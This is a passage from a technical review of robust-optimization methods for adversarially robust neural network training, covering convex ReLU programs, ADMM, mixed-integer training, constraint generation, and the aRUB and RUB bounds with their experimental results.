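and likewise for $w_i$. With $v = (2, -1)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the right side is 0.3. An example at $(0.5, 0.2)$ gives 0.8 and passes, while one at $(0.2, 0.3)$ gives 0.1, so a permitted change could switch the unit off. Making $v$ longer doesn't help, since both sides grow together. It has to change direction or become zero.

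Since no unit can switch, the network responds linearly to every permitted change, and the worst hinge loss has a formula:

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - y_k \sum_i D_{ik}\, x_k \cdot (v_i - w_i) + \epsilon\, \Big\|\sum_i D_{ik}(v_i - w_i)\Big\|_1\Big).$$

This is the linear classifier's robust loss with a weight vector that depends on the example. A solver needs an auxiliary variable for each absolute value in the norm, so each example adds its own variables, one per feature. With 600 examples and 147 features, that makes 88,200 auxiliary variables.

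The result is an upper bound on the robust loss, because the best robust network might have units that switch inside some of the boxes. If every feature of one example is smaller than $\epsilon$ in absolute value, no nonzero $v_i$ satisfies that example's constraint, so the restriction forces the whole network to zero. A bias term that the adversary cannot change prevents this.

The other difficulty is the number of patterns, which can reach about 9.4 billion with 581 examples and five features. Bai and colleagues draw random weight vectors, record which examples each one activates (on perturbed copies of the data as well), and solve the program with only those patterns. Their guarantee for this shortcut is weak. For 581 examples, it takes about 58,000 patterns to ensure, with 90% confidence, that one more random pattern has at most a 10% chance of lowering the loss, but their experiment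 used 120.

That experiment used Mammographic Masses, a small table of breast-lesion records. It compared the convex program with adversarial training, which fits the network to approximately worst-case inputs found by gradient search, here projected gradient descent (PGD). The convex program took 38 seconds and adversarial training took 143. Accuracy under a PGD attack was 75.7% for the convex program and 74.0% for adversarial training, a difference of about four test records. On clean data, adversarial training was more accurate, at 81.4% compared with 80.0%.

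The gap was larger on 600 small images of cars and horses from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The convex program reached 66.8% accuracy under attack and 78.4% on clean images, against 62.4% and 76.6% for adversarial training. Its objective was also lower, 0.65 against 0.82, even though it minimizes an upper bound, so a better network existed than the one gradient training found. On the mammography data the convex program's objective was higher, 0.97 against 0.70, so the solver had found the global optimum of a loose bound. The nonrobust convex program had the best clean accuracy on the CIFAR images, 81.0%, but only 0.4% accuracy under attack.

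### A faster solver for the same program

General-purpose solvers are slow on this program. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) replaces them with ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers. ADMM gives the loss, the penalty and the constraints separate copies of the variables, then gradually makes the copies agree over many iterations. With squared loss, each iteration solves a linear system, shrinks each weight vector by a formula, replaces negative constraint values with zero, and updates multipliers that record how far the copies still differ. The linear system's matrix never changes, so ADMM, unlike an interior-point method, factorizes it only once.

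The timings are for nominal training to tell 2s from 8s in MNIST, with 11,809 images, 24 patterns and at most 48 hidden units. This problem has 37,632 variables and 566,832 constraints. The general-purpose solver took 14,879 seconds (about four hours), ADMM took 802 seconds, and backpropagation took 74 seconds.

Test accuracy was 71.0% for the general-purpose solver and 98.9% for the other two methods. The solver's network had by far the lowest training loss, so it had overfitted. This doesn't always happen, since the solver's network reached 98.2% with cross-entropy loss. ADMM eventually converges to the global optimum, but its 98.9% network came after only ten iterations and was still far from that optimum, with a training loss of 223 compared with the solver's 1.1.

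ADMM's memory use and running time depend heavily on the number of features. For the MNIST task, the matrix it has to factorize takes up 11.3 GB in 64-bit numbers. On a similar task with clothing images, shrinking the images from 784 pixels to 196 cut ADMM's time from 424 seconds to 11, compared with 25 for backpropagation. Robust training would also require changing the method, because setting negative values to zero no longer enforces a constraint with the L1 norm of the weights on its right side.

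### Binary activations and integer variables

Kurtz and Bah (2021), in *Efficient and Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Methods for Training Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, study networks whose units output 1 if their weighted input reaches a threshold $\lambda$ and 0 otherwise. Such a network has no useful gradient, but its training problem fits a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For unit $j$ in the first layer and example $i$, a binary variable $z_{ij}$ stands for the output, and two constraints tie it to the weights:

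$$w_j \cdot x_i < \lambda + M z_{ij}, \qquad w_j \cdot x_i \ge \lambda - M(1 - z_{ij}).$$

$M$ is a number large enough to make a constraint non-binding. If $z_{ij} = 0$, the first constraint keeps the input below the threshold and the second has no effect. If $z_{ij} = 1$, the second constraint applies and the first has no effect. Later layers multiply weights by binary variables, and each product needs its own auxiliary variable to keep the program linear.

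Making this robust changes only the first-layer constraints and adds no binary variables. If no permitted change flips a first-layer output, the second layer always receives the same zeros and ones, so the class cannot change. Kurtz and Bah therefore add $r_i\|w_j\|_*$ to the left side of the first constraint and subtract it from the left side of the second, where $r_i$ is the radius for example $i$ and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm.

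However, the nominal program was already too large. On Breast Cancer Wisconsin, a dataset of 699 tumour samples with nine features, a network with 25 hidden units has about 15,000 binary variables. The solver found a global optimum within a 24-hour limit, and it scored 69.3% on test data. A local search over the same program scored 95.0%, and an ordinary network scored 91.4%. The training loss only counts errors, so many sets of weights probably tie for the optimum, and the loss does not favour those that generalize.

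For larger problems, Kurtz and Bah group the training examples into clusters and give each cluster a single activation pattern, so the number of binary variables depends on the number of clusters instead of the number of examples. After each solve, the method splits the cluster with the most errors into two. Each solve uses a random batch of only 32 or 64 examples, so the robustness constraints cover at most that batch.

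Even this heuristic is slow. Without the robust constraints, it took 74 minutes to train a network with one layer of 100 units on 1,797 small images of digits, and the network reached 76.6% accuracy. An ordinary network reached 97.2% in two seconds. With three such layers, the heuristic took more than nine hours and accuracy was 18.3%.

The robust model was tested only against random attacks, which moved every feature up or down by a fixed amount and so were much weaker than a search for the worst change. On the tumour data, whose features were scaled from 0 to 1, a small defence radius raised accuracy slightly under attacks of size 0.2, from 93.4% to 93.9%. Under attacks of size 0.5, the undefended network was the most accurate, at 83.3%. On Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, a defence radius of 0.05 cut accuracy on clean data from 89.5% to 62.4%.

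Large radii fail because the boxes around different examples can overlap. A point in the overlap belongs to both boxes, so both examples must have the same first-layer output, and hence the same class. A chain of overlapping boxes can force a whole dataset into one class. The results fit this explanation. At the largest radius, accuracy on clean data was 67.7% for the tumours and 51.1% for a housing dataset, close to the scores of about 65.5% and 50.6% from always predicting the more common class. Overlap does less damage in the convex ReLU program, where a shared pattern makes the network linear across the boxes instead of constant.

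### Adding constraints in rounds

Constraint generation, also called the cutting-plane method, lets a solver start without the full counterpart. It first solves the nominal problem. It then searches for the permitted change that most violates a constraint at the current solution, adds the constraint for that change, and solves again. It stops when the search finds no violation.

Suppose a linear classifier has nonnegative weights, no bias and one positive training example at $(1, 0.98)$. The goal is to minimize $w_1 + w_2$ while keeping the margin at 1 or more under the earlier budget set (0.1 per feature, 0.15 in total). The nominal solution is $w = (1, 0)$. The worst change lowers the first feature by 0.1. Lowering the second feature by the remaining 0.05 doesn't affect the current margin, because $w_2 = 0$, but it makes the new constraint stronger. The changed example is $(0.9, 0.93)$,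 with a margin of 0.9, so the method adds $0.9w_1 + 0.93w_2 \ge 1$.

The next solution is $(0, 1.075)$, and its worst case is $(0.95, 0.88)$, with a margin of 0.946. Adding the constraint for that case gives $w = (0.546, 0.546)$, whose worst margin is exactly 1. This solution is robust to every change in the set, so the method stops after three solves and two added constraints. Reformulation would have given the same answer in one solve, with the three multipliers $t$, $r_1$ and $r_2$.

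The search runs once per example in every round. For the earlier case of 10,000 examples with separate budget sets, the reformulation needs a million constraints to link its multipliers to the weights. Constraint generation adds at most 10,000 constraints per round and no variables, so the resulting problem is much smaller if the method stops within a few rounds.

Computational studies disagree on which approach is faster. Fischetti and Monaci (2012) found that generating constraints was up to 100 times as fast as reformulation on robust linear programs with budget sets. Bertsimas, Dunning and Lubin (2015), in *Reformulation versus cutting-planes for robust optimization*, found that neither method was consistently faster. For ellipsoidal sets, reformulation was faster on linear problems, probably because it represents the curved set with one cone constraint, while constraint generation needs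 many linear constraints to approximate it. When some variables had to be integers, neither method had a consistent advantage. Running both in parallel and stopping when either finished took 50–75% of the time of a single method. These were general optimization problems, though, and a training problem has far more uncertain constraints than most of them.

For a neural network, even the search step is hard. *Building upon MIP and "classical" optimization techniques* (Kronqvist, 2024) describes how to find the worst change to one image by solving a mixed-integer program with one binary variable per ReLU. This method works for networks with a few hundred units, but each adversarial example needs its own program, so producing many this way isn't feasible.

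In *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, Zhao and Kronqvist (2024) therefore fix a small set of adversarial images in advance. Starting from a trained network, they look for the smallest change to the weights that gives each of these images its correct class without raising the training loss. Fifty images, each with nine wrong classes, give 450 constraints in total. These are nonconvex in the weights, so the method replaces them with linear approximations at the current weights and solves the resulting quadratic program. It then approximates the constraints again at the new weights, adds the new approximations to the old ones, and repeats for 20 rounds. It collects candidate networks during these rounds, then picks one that balances training loss against errors on the adversarial images.

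Unlike ordinary constraint generation, this method never checks for new violations, so it misses images that become vulnerable when the weights change. Because the constraints are nonconvex, a linear approximation can also exclude good weights. Zhao and Kronqvist give no convergence guarantee, but they prove that a finite set of adversarial images would be enough for full robustness. Their proof covers every box with small balls on which the class cannot change. With their suggested threshold of $10^{-5}$ and outputs that change no faster than the input, this requires at least $10^{3136}$ balls for a single MNIST image.

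In practice, 50 images made the networks much more robust. On MNIST, a convolutional network with 162,710 weights went from 4.0% to 65.9% accuracy under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.1, while its clean accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 98.5%. Adding the same number of adversarial images to ordinary training gave 5.5%. On CIFAR-10, a network with 174,970 weights improved from 30.5% to 43.5%. However, choosing the 50 images required attacking the entire training set and taking the ones misclassified most badly. The experiments also don't compare the method with adversarial training.

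The table summarizes the robust runs but leaves out auxiliary variables for norms and products. The accuracies aren't comparable across rows because the attacks differ.

| Design | Data and network | Variables | Constraints | Time | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 581 lesion records, up to 240 units | 1,200 | 139,440 | 38 s | 75.7% (PGD) |
| Bai and colleagues | 600 CIFAR-10 images, up to 72 units | 10,584 | 43,200 | not given | 66.8% (PGD) |
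| Kurtz and Bah | Tumour samples in batches of 32, 100 units | 1,100 weights, up to 2,040 binary | about 6,500 | 5–7 min without robustness | 93.9% (random, size 0.2) |
| Zhao and Kronqvist | MNIST, 50 adversarial images, convolutional network | 162,710 | about 9,000 in the last round | 9 h | 65.9% (PGD) |

### When a solver is worth the wait

GPU solvers may raise these limits somewhat. PDLP, a first-order method from Google researchers, solves linear programs by multiplying the constraint matrix by vectors, without factorizing a matrix. GPUs do these multiplications well, and NVIDIA's cuOpt library runs PDLP on them. Its solutions are moderately accurate, which the ADMM results suggest is enough for training. The convex ReLU program with hinge loss would become a linear program if an L1 penalty replaced the Euclidean norms.

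Memory would still be a problem for a general-purpose version. In the MNIST task with 2s and 8s, the pattern constraints have up to 444 million nonzero entries, or 3.6 GB, although they are just 48 copies of a 74 MB data matrix with some signs flipped. A solver written for this problem could store the data once. Speed is also a problem, because even the 137-fold speedup of NVIDIA's portfolio solver would cut the four-hour solve to 109 seconds, which is longer than backpropagation took on a CPU.

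A solver is still a sensible choice for training a network with one hidden layer on a table with a few dozen features and a few hundred or a few thousand rows. It is also useful when someone needs a proven optimum, for example to find out whether poor robustness comes from the model or from its training. The CIFAR-10 objectives above are an example of that use.

Solving the problem for an eighth, a quarter and half of the examples gives a growth rate that can be extrapolated to show early whether the full problem is out of reach. With constraint generation, the total time also depends on how the time per round grows. In Zhao and Kronqvist's MNIST experiment, the quadratic program took 30 seconds in the first round and 51 minutes in the twentieth. For an integer program, a longer run rarely helps if the optimality gap (the difference between the best solution so far and the proven bound) stops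 shrinking after the first hour.

A faster solver won't fix some failures. If most weight vectors are zero, or the network gives nearly every input the same class, the uncertainty set is probably too large for constraints that forbid switching. Very low training loss with poor test accuracy suggests overfitting, and stopping earlier or regularizing more will help more than a better solver. If the problem fits only after most of the examples are dropped, the guarantee no longer covers the whole dataset, and that guarantee was the main reason to use a solver.

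## Removing the added variables by algebra

Elimination means solving for the per-example variables algebraically before training starts. If a formula gives the best value of a variable for any weights, it can replace the variable in the objective. The constraints are then unnecessary, because the formula always satisfies them. The result is an unconstrained loss that minibatch gradient descent can minimize.

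### From slack variables to the hinge loss

The support vector machine is the simplest case. In the form a solver would receive, it is

$$\min_{w,b,s}\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 - s_i,\;\; s_i \ge 0,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of weight decay. For a two-class version of MNIST, such as odd against even digits, this has 60,000 slack variables and 120,000 constraints. With $w$ and $b$ fixed, each slack appears only in its own two constraints, so the problem splits into 60,000 problems with one variable each. The objective rises with $s_i$, so the best $s_i$ is the smallest permitted value, which is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b))$.

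Replacing each slack with the hinge loss leaves the minimum unchanged, because minimizing over all the variables at once gives the same result as minimizing over the slacks first and then the weights. This leaves only 785 numbers to train. The robust version for a box of radius 0.1 adds the earlier term $0.1\,\|w\|_1$ inside the maximum. If the objective used squared slacks, the same expression would be squared.

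The same algebra works when the loss comes from a neural network. *Holistic Deep Learning* (Bertsimas, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to do well on the worst possible subset of $a$ training examples. The dual of the problem of choosing that subset has one shared variable $\tau$ and one variable $u_i$ per example, with $u_i \ge 0$ and $\tau + u_i$ at least as large as the example's loss. The best $u_i$ is therefore the loss minus $\tau$, or zero if that is negative. Gradient descent then trains $\tau$ along with the weights.

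Budget sets allow elimination too, even when every example has its own. In the earlier example with two features, the formula $r_j = \max(0, |w_j| - t)$ removes every multiplier except $t$. The remaining cost is

$$0.15\,t + 0.1 \sum_j \max(0,\, |w_j| - t).$$

Its slope is 0.15, minus 0.1 for each weight larger than $t$ in absolute value. The slope turns positive at the second-largest absolute weight, so that is the best $t$. If the limits differ between examples, the code can sort the absolute weights once from largest to smallest, then add up each example's limits in that order until they reach the budget. The best $t$ is the absolute weight at which this happens, or zero if the limits never reach the budget. Training then doesn't need the 1,010,000 multipliers counted earlier for 10,000 examples.

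All these variables have simple formulas, and training minimizes over them just as it minimizes over the weights. The robust counterpart of a neural network, however, maximizes over some of its added variables, and the best values of the others generally have no formula. Bertsimas and colleagues published two methods in 2021 that avoid these problems, aRUB by approximating the network and RUB by restricting the uncertainty set.

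### aRUB: linearize the network but not the loss

Let $g_k(x)$ be the score of a wrong class $k$ minus the score of the right class, so that a positive gap means a mistake. aRUB, short for Approximate Robust Upper Bound, replaces the gap by its tangent at the training input, $g_k(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x g_k(x)$. The tangent is linear in $\delta$, so over a $p$-norm ball of radius $\rho$ the dual norm, written here as the $q$-norm, gives its maximum. With cross-entropy, the loss for one example is

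$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \ne y} \exp\big(g_k(x) + \rho\,\|\nabla_x g_k(x)\|_q\big)\Big).$$

For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same at every input and the formula is exact. Backpropagation recomputes a network's gradient each time training uses the example, so nothing needs to be stored.

A simpler method linearizes the whole loss, which gives $\ell + \rho\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|_q$. Bertsimas and colleagues use it as a baseline, but it can underestimate the worst-case loss. Suppose there are two classes, the gap is $-5$, and the worst change raises it by 6, to 1. The loss then rises from 0.007 to 1.31, but it is almost flat at a gap of $-5$, so its tangent there predicts only 0.047. aRUB linearizes only the gap and puts the resulting value of 1 into the true loss, which gives 1.31. The output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear in the input, so the tangent to the gap is exact as long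 as no hidden unit switches on or off.

When a unit does switch, aRUB can be too low. Take a network with one input and the gap

$$g(x) = \max(0,\, 2x - 0.1) - \max(0,\, 0.1 - x),$$

at $x = 0$, where the input may change by up to 0.2. The gap is $-0.1$ and its slope is 1, so aRUB estimates a worst gap of 0.1. The true worst gap is 0.3, at $x = 0.2$. The first unit is off at $x = 0$ and adds nothing to the gradient there, but it switches on once $x$ passes 0.05.

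Bertsimas and colleagues checked how often this matters by comparing the aRUB loss with the loss under PGD attacks every 500 training steps, for all the networks they trained on 46 tabular datasets. For the L-infinity ball, aRUB was the larger of the two 99% of the time at radii from 0.0008 to 0.01. This fell to 95% at a radius of 0.1, 86% at 0.3 and 79% at 1. These figures probably flatter aRUB, because a PGD attack can miss the worst change. (At a radius of zero, where the two losses are identical, the figure was 94%, so rounding may explain some of the failures.)

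They suggest that bounding each wrong class separately can make up for an inaccurate tangent, because it lets the attacker use a different change for each class, which raises the estimate. With two classes, there is only one wrong class, so this offset disappears.

### Training through a gradient

The aRUB loss contains a gradient with respect to the input, so training the weights requires differentiating through that gradient. This is called double backpropagation, which *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) traces to a 1992 paper by Drucker and Le Cun. Deep-learning libraries can do it automatically, but they must keep the computation graph of the first gradient in memory, as *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) notes for a similar penalty. PyTorch keeps this graph when the first gradient is computed with `create_graph=True`.

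In a ReLU network, the gradient with respect to the input depends on the biases only through which units are on, and a small change to a bias usually switches none of them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* shows that a penalty on this gradient therefore gives the biases no training signal. In aRUB, the biases still learn from the $g_k(x)$ term, but they get no training signal from the norm, even though moving a bias far enough to switch off a steep unit could shrink it.

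Batch normalization causes a more practical problem. It rescales each activation using the mean and variance of the current batch, so every output depends on all the inputs in the batch. Code usually computes the input gradients for a whole batch by differentiating the sum of the outputs, but this gives the correct gradients only if each output depends on its own input alone. *Genome-to-Image Translation* (2026) calls batch normalization mathematically incompatible with gradient penalties. It replaces five of its seven candidate networks with one that uses layer normalization, which treats each example separately.

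aRUB can still work with batch normalization, however. In *A Robust Optimization Approach against Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images*, Lundqvist (2023) used aRUB to train a network with many batch-normalization layers, and it resisted attacks much better than an ordinary network. A developer can measure batch normalization's effect by backpropagating one image's output alone and comparing that image's gradient with the one from the summed outputs.

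Each wrong class needs its own gradient, so the computation also grows with the number of classes, from nine gradients per image for MNIST to 999 for ImageNet. *ROAD* (2026), a paper on image generation, estimates a related penalty with less computation. It penalizes the squared gradients of all the outputs of a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. Instead of computing one gradient per output, it computes the gradients of a few random combinations of the outputs, squares the length of each and averages the results. Averaging $P$ gradients before squaring would make the estimate $P$ times too small. This method doesn't carry over directly to aRUB, which needs a separate norm for each class inside an exponential, but it could be used if the aRUB loss were replaced with a plain penalty on all the squared gradients.

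### RUB: split the network by convexity

RUB, the Robust Upper Bound, gives a guarantee that aRUB cannot. Its derivation is easiest to follow for one hidden layer. Write the gap as $\sum_j c_j \max(0, z_j)$ plus a constant, where $z_j$ is the input to hidden unit $j$ and is linear in $\delta$. Units with positive $c_j$ make the gap convex in $\delta$, and units with negative $c_j$ make it concave. Two identities turn each ReLU into something linear:

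$$\max(0, z) = \max_{0 \le s \le 1} s z, \qquad -\max(0, z) = \min_{0 \le t \le 1} (-t z).$$

The first introduces a variable $s_j$ for each convex unit and the second a variable $t_j$ for each concave one. (Bertsimas and colleagues get them from convex and concave conjugates, which also work for deeper networks, with a new set of $s$ and $t$ for each hidden layer.) For fixed $s$ and $t$, the gap is linear in $\delta$, so the worst change costs $\rho\,\|v\|_q$, where

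$$v = \sum_{c_j > 0} c_j s_j w_j - \sum_{c_j < 0} |c_j|\, t_j w_j$$

and $w_j$ holds the input weights of unit $j$.

Training could minimize over $t$ along with the weights, but the maximum over $s$ has to go. With an L1 ball, the dual norm is the L-infinity norm, which is the largest of the numbers $v_1, -v_1, v_2, -v_2$ and so on. For $d$ inputs, that is a maximum over $2d$ terms, each linear in $s$. The order of two maxima doesn't matter, so one can pick a term first and then find the best $s$ for it. Choosing a term amounts to moving a single input $m$ up or down by the full radius. The best $s_j$ is then 1 if unit $j$ is on at the changed input and 0 if it is off, which brings back the ordinary ReLU. The bound is

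$$\max_{m,\,\pm} \bigg[ \sum_{c_j > 0} c_j \max\big(0,\, z_j(x \pm \rho e_m)\big) - \sum_{c_j < 0} |c_j|\, t_j\, z_j(x \pm \rho e_m) \bigg] + \text{constant},$$

where $e_m$ is 1 at input $m$ and 0 elsewhere. In geometric terms, replacing the concave units with straight lines leaves a convex function, whose maximum over a ball with corners is at a corner. An L1 ball has only $2d$ corners.

This step fails for other norms. A Euclidean ball has no corners, and its norm is not the maximum of a finite list, so $s$ stays inside the norm. Finding the best $s$ then means maximizing a convex function over a box, which has $2^{200}$ corners for 200 convex units. For the L-infinity ball, the dual norm is the maximum of a finite list, but the list has a term for every pattern of signs, which would be $2^{784}$ terms for MNIST.

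An L1 ball can enclose a ball in another norm, but the L1 ball is then a much larger set. For MNIST, an L1 ball of radius 2.8 contains the Euclidean ball of radius 0.1, but the largest L-infinity ball it contains has radius 0.0036, which is less than one gray level out of 255.

Optimizing the remaining unknown, $t$, would bring back one variable for each pair of hidden unit and wrong class, or 5,400 per MNIST image for the network counted earlier. RUB sets $t_j$ to 1 if unit $j$ is on at the unchanged input and to 0 if it is off. Any values between 0 and 1 keep the bound valid, because $\max(0, z)$ is never less than $tz$. With RUB's choice of $t$, setting $s$ to the same on-off pattern would reproduce aRUB. RUB takes the maximum over all $s$, so for an L1 ball its estimate is never below aRUB's.

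In the one-input example, RUB evaluates the gap at $x = 0.2$ and $x = -0.2$. At 0.2, the first unit adds 0.3. The second unit was on at $x = 0$, so RUB replaces it with the line $-(0.1 - x)$, which adds another 0.1. The bound is 0.4, while the true value is 0.3 and aRUB's estimate is 0.1. Setting $t = 0$ would have given exactly 0.3, so the fixed rule gives a valid bound but not the tightest one.

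### The price of two copies per input

RUB removes the per-example variables but requires extra evaluations. An MNIST image needs 1,568 copies, a CIFAR-10 image needs 6,144, and a 224 × 224-pixel color photograph needs 301,056.

For a network with three hidden layers of 200 units, each copy has about 1,000 intermediate values, because RUB needs two versions of the second and third layers. Storing these values for every copy takes about 0.8 GB in 32-bit numbers for a batch of 128 MNIST images. Even with hidden layers this small, a single photograph would take 1.2 GB and a batch of 128 photographs 154 GB.

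Some of this computation and memory use is avoidable. Changing one input shifts the first layer's output, before the activation, by a multiple of one column of its weights, so the code can add that multiple instead of repeating the whole multiplication. Only the copy that attains the maximum affects the gradient, so an implementation could run all the copies in small groups without storing activations, find the worst one for each wrong class, and backpropagate through those alone. That would fix the memory problem, but the forward passes would still take time.

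### Speed and accuracy in 2021

Bertsimas and colleagues trained more than 40,000 networks, nearly all with three hidden layers of 200 units. They used 46 tables from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small datasets, as well as MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten classes). The table gives the average number of batches each method processed per second. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, trains on inputs altered by a one-step attack.

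| Method | UCI tables | Image datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal training | 712.6 | 473 |
| Linearized loss (baseline) | 465 | 343.5 |
| FGSM | not given | 86 |
| aRUB, L-infinity ball | 18.8 | 56.4 |
| aRUB, L1 ball | 17.5 | 53.1 |
| RUB | 65.1 | 4.8 |
| PGD | 4.5 | 3.7 |

RUB was the fastest of the stronger methods on the tabular datasets, which have few features and so need few copies. On images it was about eleven times slower than aRUB, because it used too much memory for the GPU to process all the copies in parallel.

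The accuracy comparison uses settings chosen separately for each method and each attack, including the radius used in training. The next table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly under L-infinity attacks, using the lower of the scores from a PGD attack and a one-step attack. The aRUB column is for the version trained on the L-infinity ball.

| Dataset and attack radius | Nominal | aRUB | RUB | PGD |
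|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.01 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 81.9 | 97.0 | 86.1 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 23.3 | 90.0 | 68.5 | 93.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 58.3 | 79.8 | 65.1 | 80.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1.0 | 16.4 | 12.2 | 55.8 | 31.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 39.2 | 42.5 | 45.1 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 9.9 | 29.1 | 21.6 | 25.3 |

At small radii, aRUB did about as well as PGD on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Its tangent approximation gets less accurate as the radius grows, and at the largest radii even the linearized loss often beat it. The UCI results were similar. aRUB and PGD did best at radii below 0.1, PGD alone did best at larger radii, and RUB did best at the largest.

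RUB's lead at large radii may not reflect true robustness. At an L-infinity radius of 5, the largest tested, its accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST was still 37.8%. The experiments either scaled pixels from 0 to 1 or standardized them, and either way a change of 5 exceeds the full range from black to white. An attacker could therefore turn every picture into the same gray square. The classifier can assign only one class to that square, so only pictures of that class, about 10% of the total, could be truly robust. The attacks must have missed harmful changes to most of the pictures that counted as robust, and they may have done so at somewhat smaller radii too.

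The tabular results raise a similar doubt. At a Euclidean radius of 10, RUB beat PGD by more than 15% on eight tables and lost on only three. But two random rows of a table with nine standardized features are typically about 4 apart, so a ball of radius 10 around a row would usually contain many rows from other classes.

The guarantees are better evidence because they don't depend on an attack. If RUB's bound on every gap is negative, no change to the image within the L1 ball can alter the prediction. On Fashion-MNIST, networks trained with RUB had this guarantee for 86.0% of test images at an L1 radius of 2.8 and for 67.0% at a radius of 28. The figures were 85.6% and 47.5% for networks trained with aRUB on the L1 ball, and 78.8% and 15.6% for networks trained with PGD. The PGD networks may be more robust than this, since nothing in their training made the bound tight. On MNIST, RUB's guarantee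 covered 97.1% of images at a radius of 2.8 and 75.0% at 28.

Under actual L1 attacks, RUB and aRUB had almost equal accuracy at these radii, so RUB's benefit there was the proof. At a radius of 28 on Fashion-MNIST, for example, RUB scored 75.7% and aRUB 75.9%.

Every method did poorly on CIFAR-10, partly because the network was small and fully connected. Even without an attack, none got above 55% accuracy. A convolutional network trained with aRUB reached 72.0%. Under a PGD attack of Euclidean radius 1, its accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 60.3% for the L1 version of aRUB, 60.0% for PGD training and 48.2% for nominal training. RUB has no results for this network. Bertsimas and colleagues extended part of the theory to convolution and pooling, but left the computation for later because of its memory needs.

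Robust training also improved accuracy on clean data. On CIFAR-10, aRUB raised it from about 46% to 54% with the small network, but by less than one percentage point with the convolutional network. Part of the larger gain may come from tuning, since the robust methods were tuned over eleven radii and nominal training had no radius to tune.

### Later tests of aRUB

Follow-up work has mostly used aRUB. In *Holistic Deep Learning*, Bertsimas and colleagues used it as the robust part of a loss that also rewards stability across training subsets and sparsity (many weights equal to zero). It slowed training by a factor of 2.7 on average, compared with about 8 for the image datasets in the earlier speed test. With AlexNet, an older convolutional network, aRUB alone raised MNIST accuracy under PGD attacks of radius 0.1 from 49.6% to 78.4%. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.01, it made almost no difference: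 accuracy was 27.1%, compared with 26.7% without it. The settings balanced accuracy, robustness, stability and sparsity, so tuning for robustness alone might have helped more. Also training for the worst subset raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 29.1%, and adding sparsity raised it to 30.6%.

Lundqvist's thesis at Aalto University is a more independent test, on larger images and a more modern network. It used ResNet-18, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, to classify retina photographs, pictures of moles and chest X-rays as healthy or diseased. All images were 223 × 223 pixels. The training radius was 0.001, about a quarter of a gray level, and the attacks used radii up to 0.005. The thesis trained the network with each method on ten random splits of each dataset.

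PGD training was slightly more robust than aRUB on the retina photographs and X-rays, and both kept more than 60% accuracy on the retina photographs at the largest radius. On the moles, aRUB did better against large attacks, staying above 60% while PGD training fell below 50%. However, aRUB had the lowest accuracy on clean images in all three datasets, and its results varied most between splits. Its training loss was still falling when training stopped after ten epochs, so longer training might have helped.

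aRUB's speed advantage was much smaller than in 2021. PGD training took 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as aRUB, whereas in the earlier experiments aRUB had processed about 15 times as many image batches per second. On the retina photographs, nominal training took 3.2 hours, aRUB 10.5 hours and PGD 14.6 hours. Lundqvist used ten PGD steps and points out that others usually use more, which would widen the gap. Image loading, which every method has to do, probably also narrows the gap.

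aRUB was also hard to start. At a radius of 0.001 the loss got stuck, so Lundqvist trained for three epochs at a tenth of that radius before switching to the full one. Limiting the size of each gradient step helped as well. The number of pixels may explain the difficulty. For the L-infinity ball, the aRUB term adds up the absolute derivatives for 149,187 input values. If they average 0.01, the term is 1.5 even at this tiny radius, which is enough to swamp the small gaps of an untrained final layer. PGD training needed the same gentle start on some splits.

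Lundqvist also tested aRUB for the L1 ball, and it did no better than nominal training against these L-infinity attacks. Lundqvist names each version after the dual norm in the loss, whereas the original paper names it after the uncertainty set, so "aRUB-L1" in the thesis is "aRUB-L∞" in the original paper.

Lundqvist left RUB out of the main comparison because it doesn't scale to such images. A preliminary attempt to use it only in the final fully connected layers performed poorly. Those layers receive 512 numbers, so RUB would need just 1,024 copies. However, its guarantee would cover changes to these internal features, not to the pixels.

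*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) also uses a penalty but avoids the input gradient and double backpropagation. It penalizes the network's response along a few sensitive input directions, which it recomputes at each step. In an experiment with 784 inputs, removing seven such directions from adversarial changes eliminated about two-thirds of the changes' effect, while removing seven random directions made almost no difference. Training took as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. Like aRUB, the method is meant for small changes, and multi-step adversarial training was substantially better at large radii.

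## Replacing one weight per example with a few shared numbers

So far, the adversary has had a separate limit for every example, but in distributionally robust optimization (DRO), one limit covers the whole dataset. The adversary can change the data distribution, such as by making a rare kind of example more common, and the model has to do well under the worst distribution within the limit. DRO is useful when the model will be used on a different population from the one behind the training data, or when a small group's errors hardly affect the average.

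The simplest version only reweights the training examples. Nominal training gives each of the $N$ losses $\ell_i$ a weight of $1/N$. Here the adversary chooses nonnegative weights $q_i$ that sum to 1 and stay within a set $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \sum_{i=1}^N q_i\, \ell_i(\theta).$$

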